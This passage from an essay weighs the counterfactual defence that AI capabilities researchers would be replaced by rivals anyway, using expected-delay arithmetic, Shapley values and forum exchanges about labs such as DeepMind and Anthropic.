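This defence applies the but-for test. It is sound when the speaker is right about what others would have done, but few people can know that. Suppose a researcher is 80 per cent sure that a rival would do the same work within six months, and thinks it would otherwise take five years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.4 years, almost three times the six months the researcher has in mind. By Clancy's figures, many ordinary ideas would take decades to be discovered a second time, so being confident about a rival requires some evidence about that rival.

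People who use the defence also tend to have reasons to want it to be true. Conjecture pointed out in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that investors' money, publications and prestige all reward work that makes AI more capable, and argued that researchers should demand stronger evidence before accepting an excuse for doing it. A commenter who had worked on safety at DeepMind replied that the pressures there mostly discouraged such work, because safety researchers were uncomfortable about contributing to a disaster and their friends respected them for avoiding it.

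Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations "would quickly add up". If a hundred people each brought powerful AI forward by three days, and the effects added together, it would arrive about ten months sooner. The same commenter objected that people use the defence only to claim that the harm is small, not as a reason to speed AI up. That is a fair reading, but someone who does the work for other reasons still relies on the harm being small, and the combined harm from everyone who reasons this way may not be small.

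The defence also assumes that rivals would have behaved the same way in any case. In the earlier example, laboratory B was four years early. But B might have started only because it saw A making progress, and might otherwise have been just one year early. Under this assumption, the result without A would come from C, in 2028. A's but-for contribution doubles from two years to four, and its Shapley value rises from 3.7 to 4.8. DeepMind may have been such a laboratory, since GPT-3 spurred on its language work.

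In a 2023 forum exchange about whether a careful AI company does more good than harm, one participant thought that each serious new competitor encourages others to invest. They guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release products sooner. The other participant doubted that one more company matters much in a crowded field, and objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. The crowded-field argument is stronger for 2023 than for 2019, when fewer companies were competing.

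Some versions of the defence concern how the work gets done as well as when. If a less careful company would have reached the same result a year later, a careful one might do good by getting there first. This is still a but-for argument, and it needs evidence that the careful company did something the less careful one would not have done, and that its lead did not make the less careful one hurry.

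If another laboratory would soon have scaled language models anyway, as the defence holds, Amodei's group deserves little blame for the timing and equally little credit for bringing about any good that comes of it. Its members could still claim priority for what they published first.
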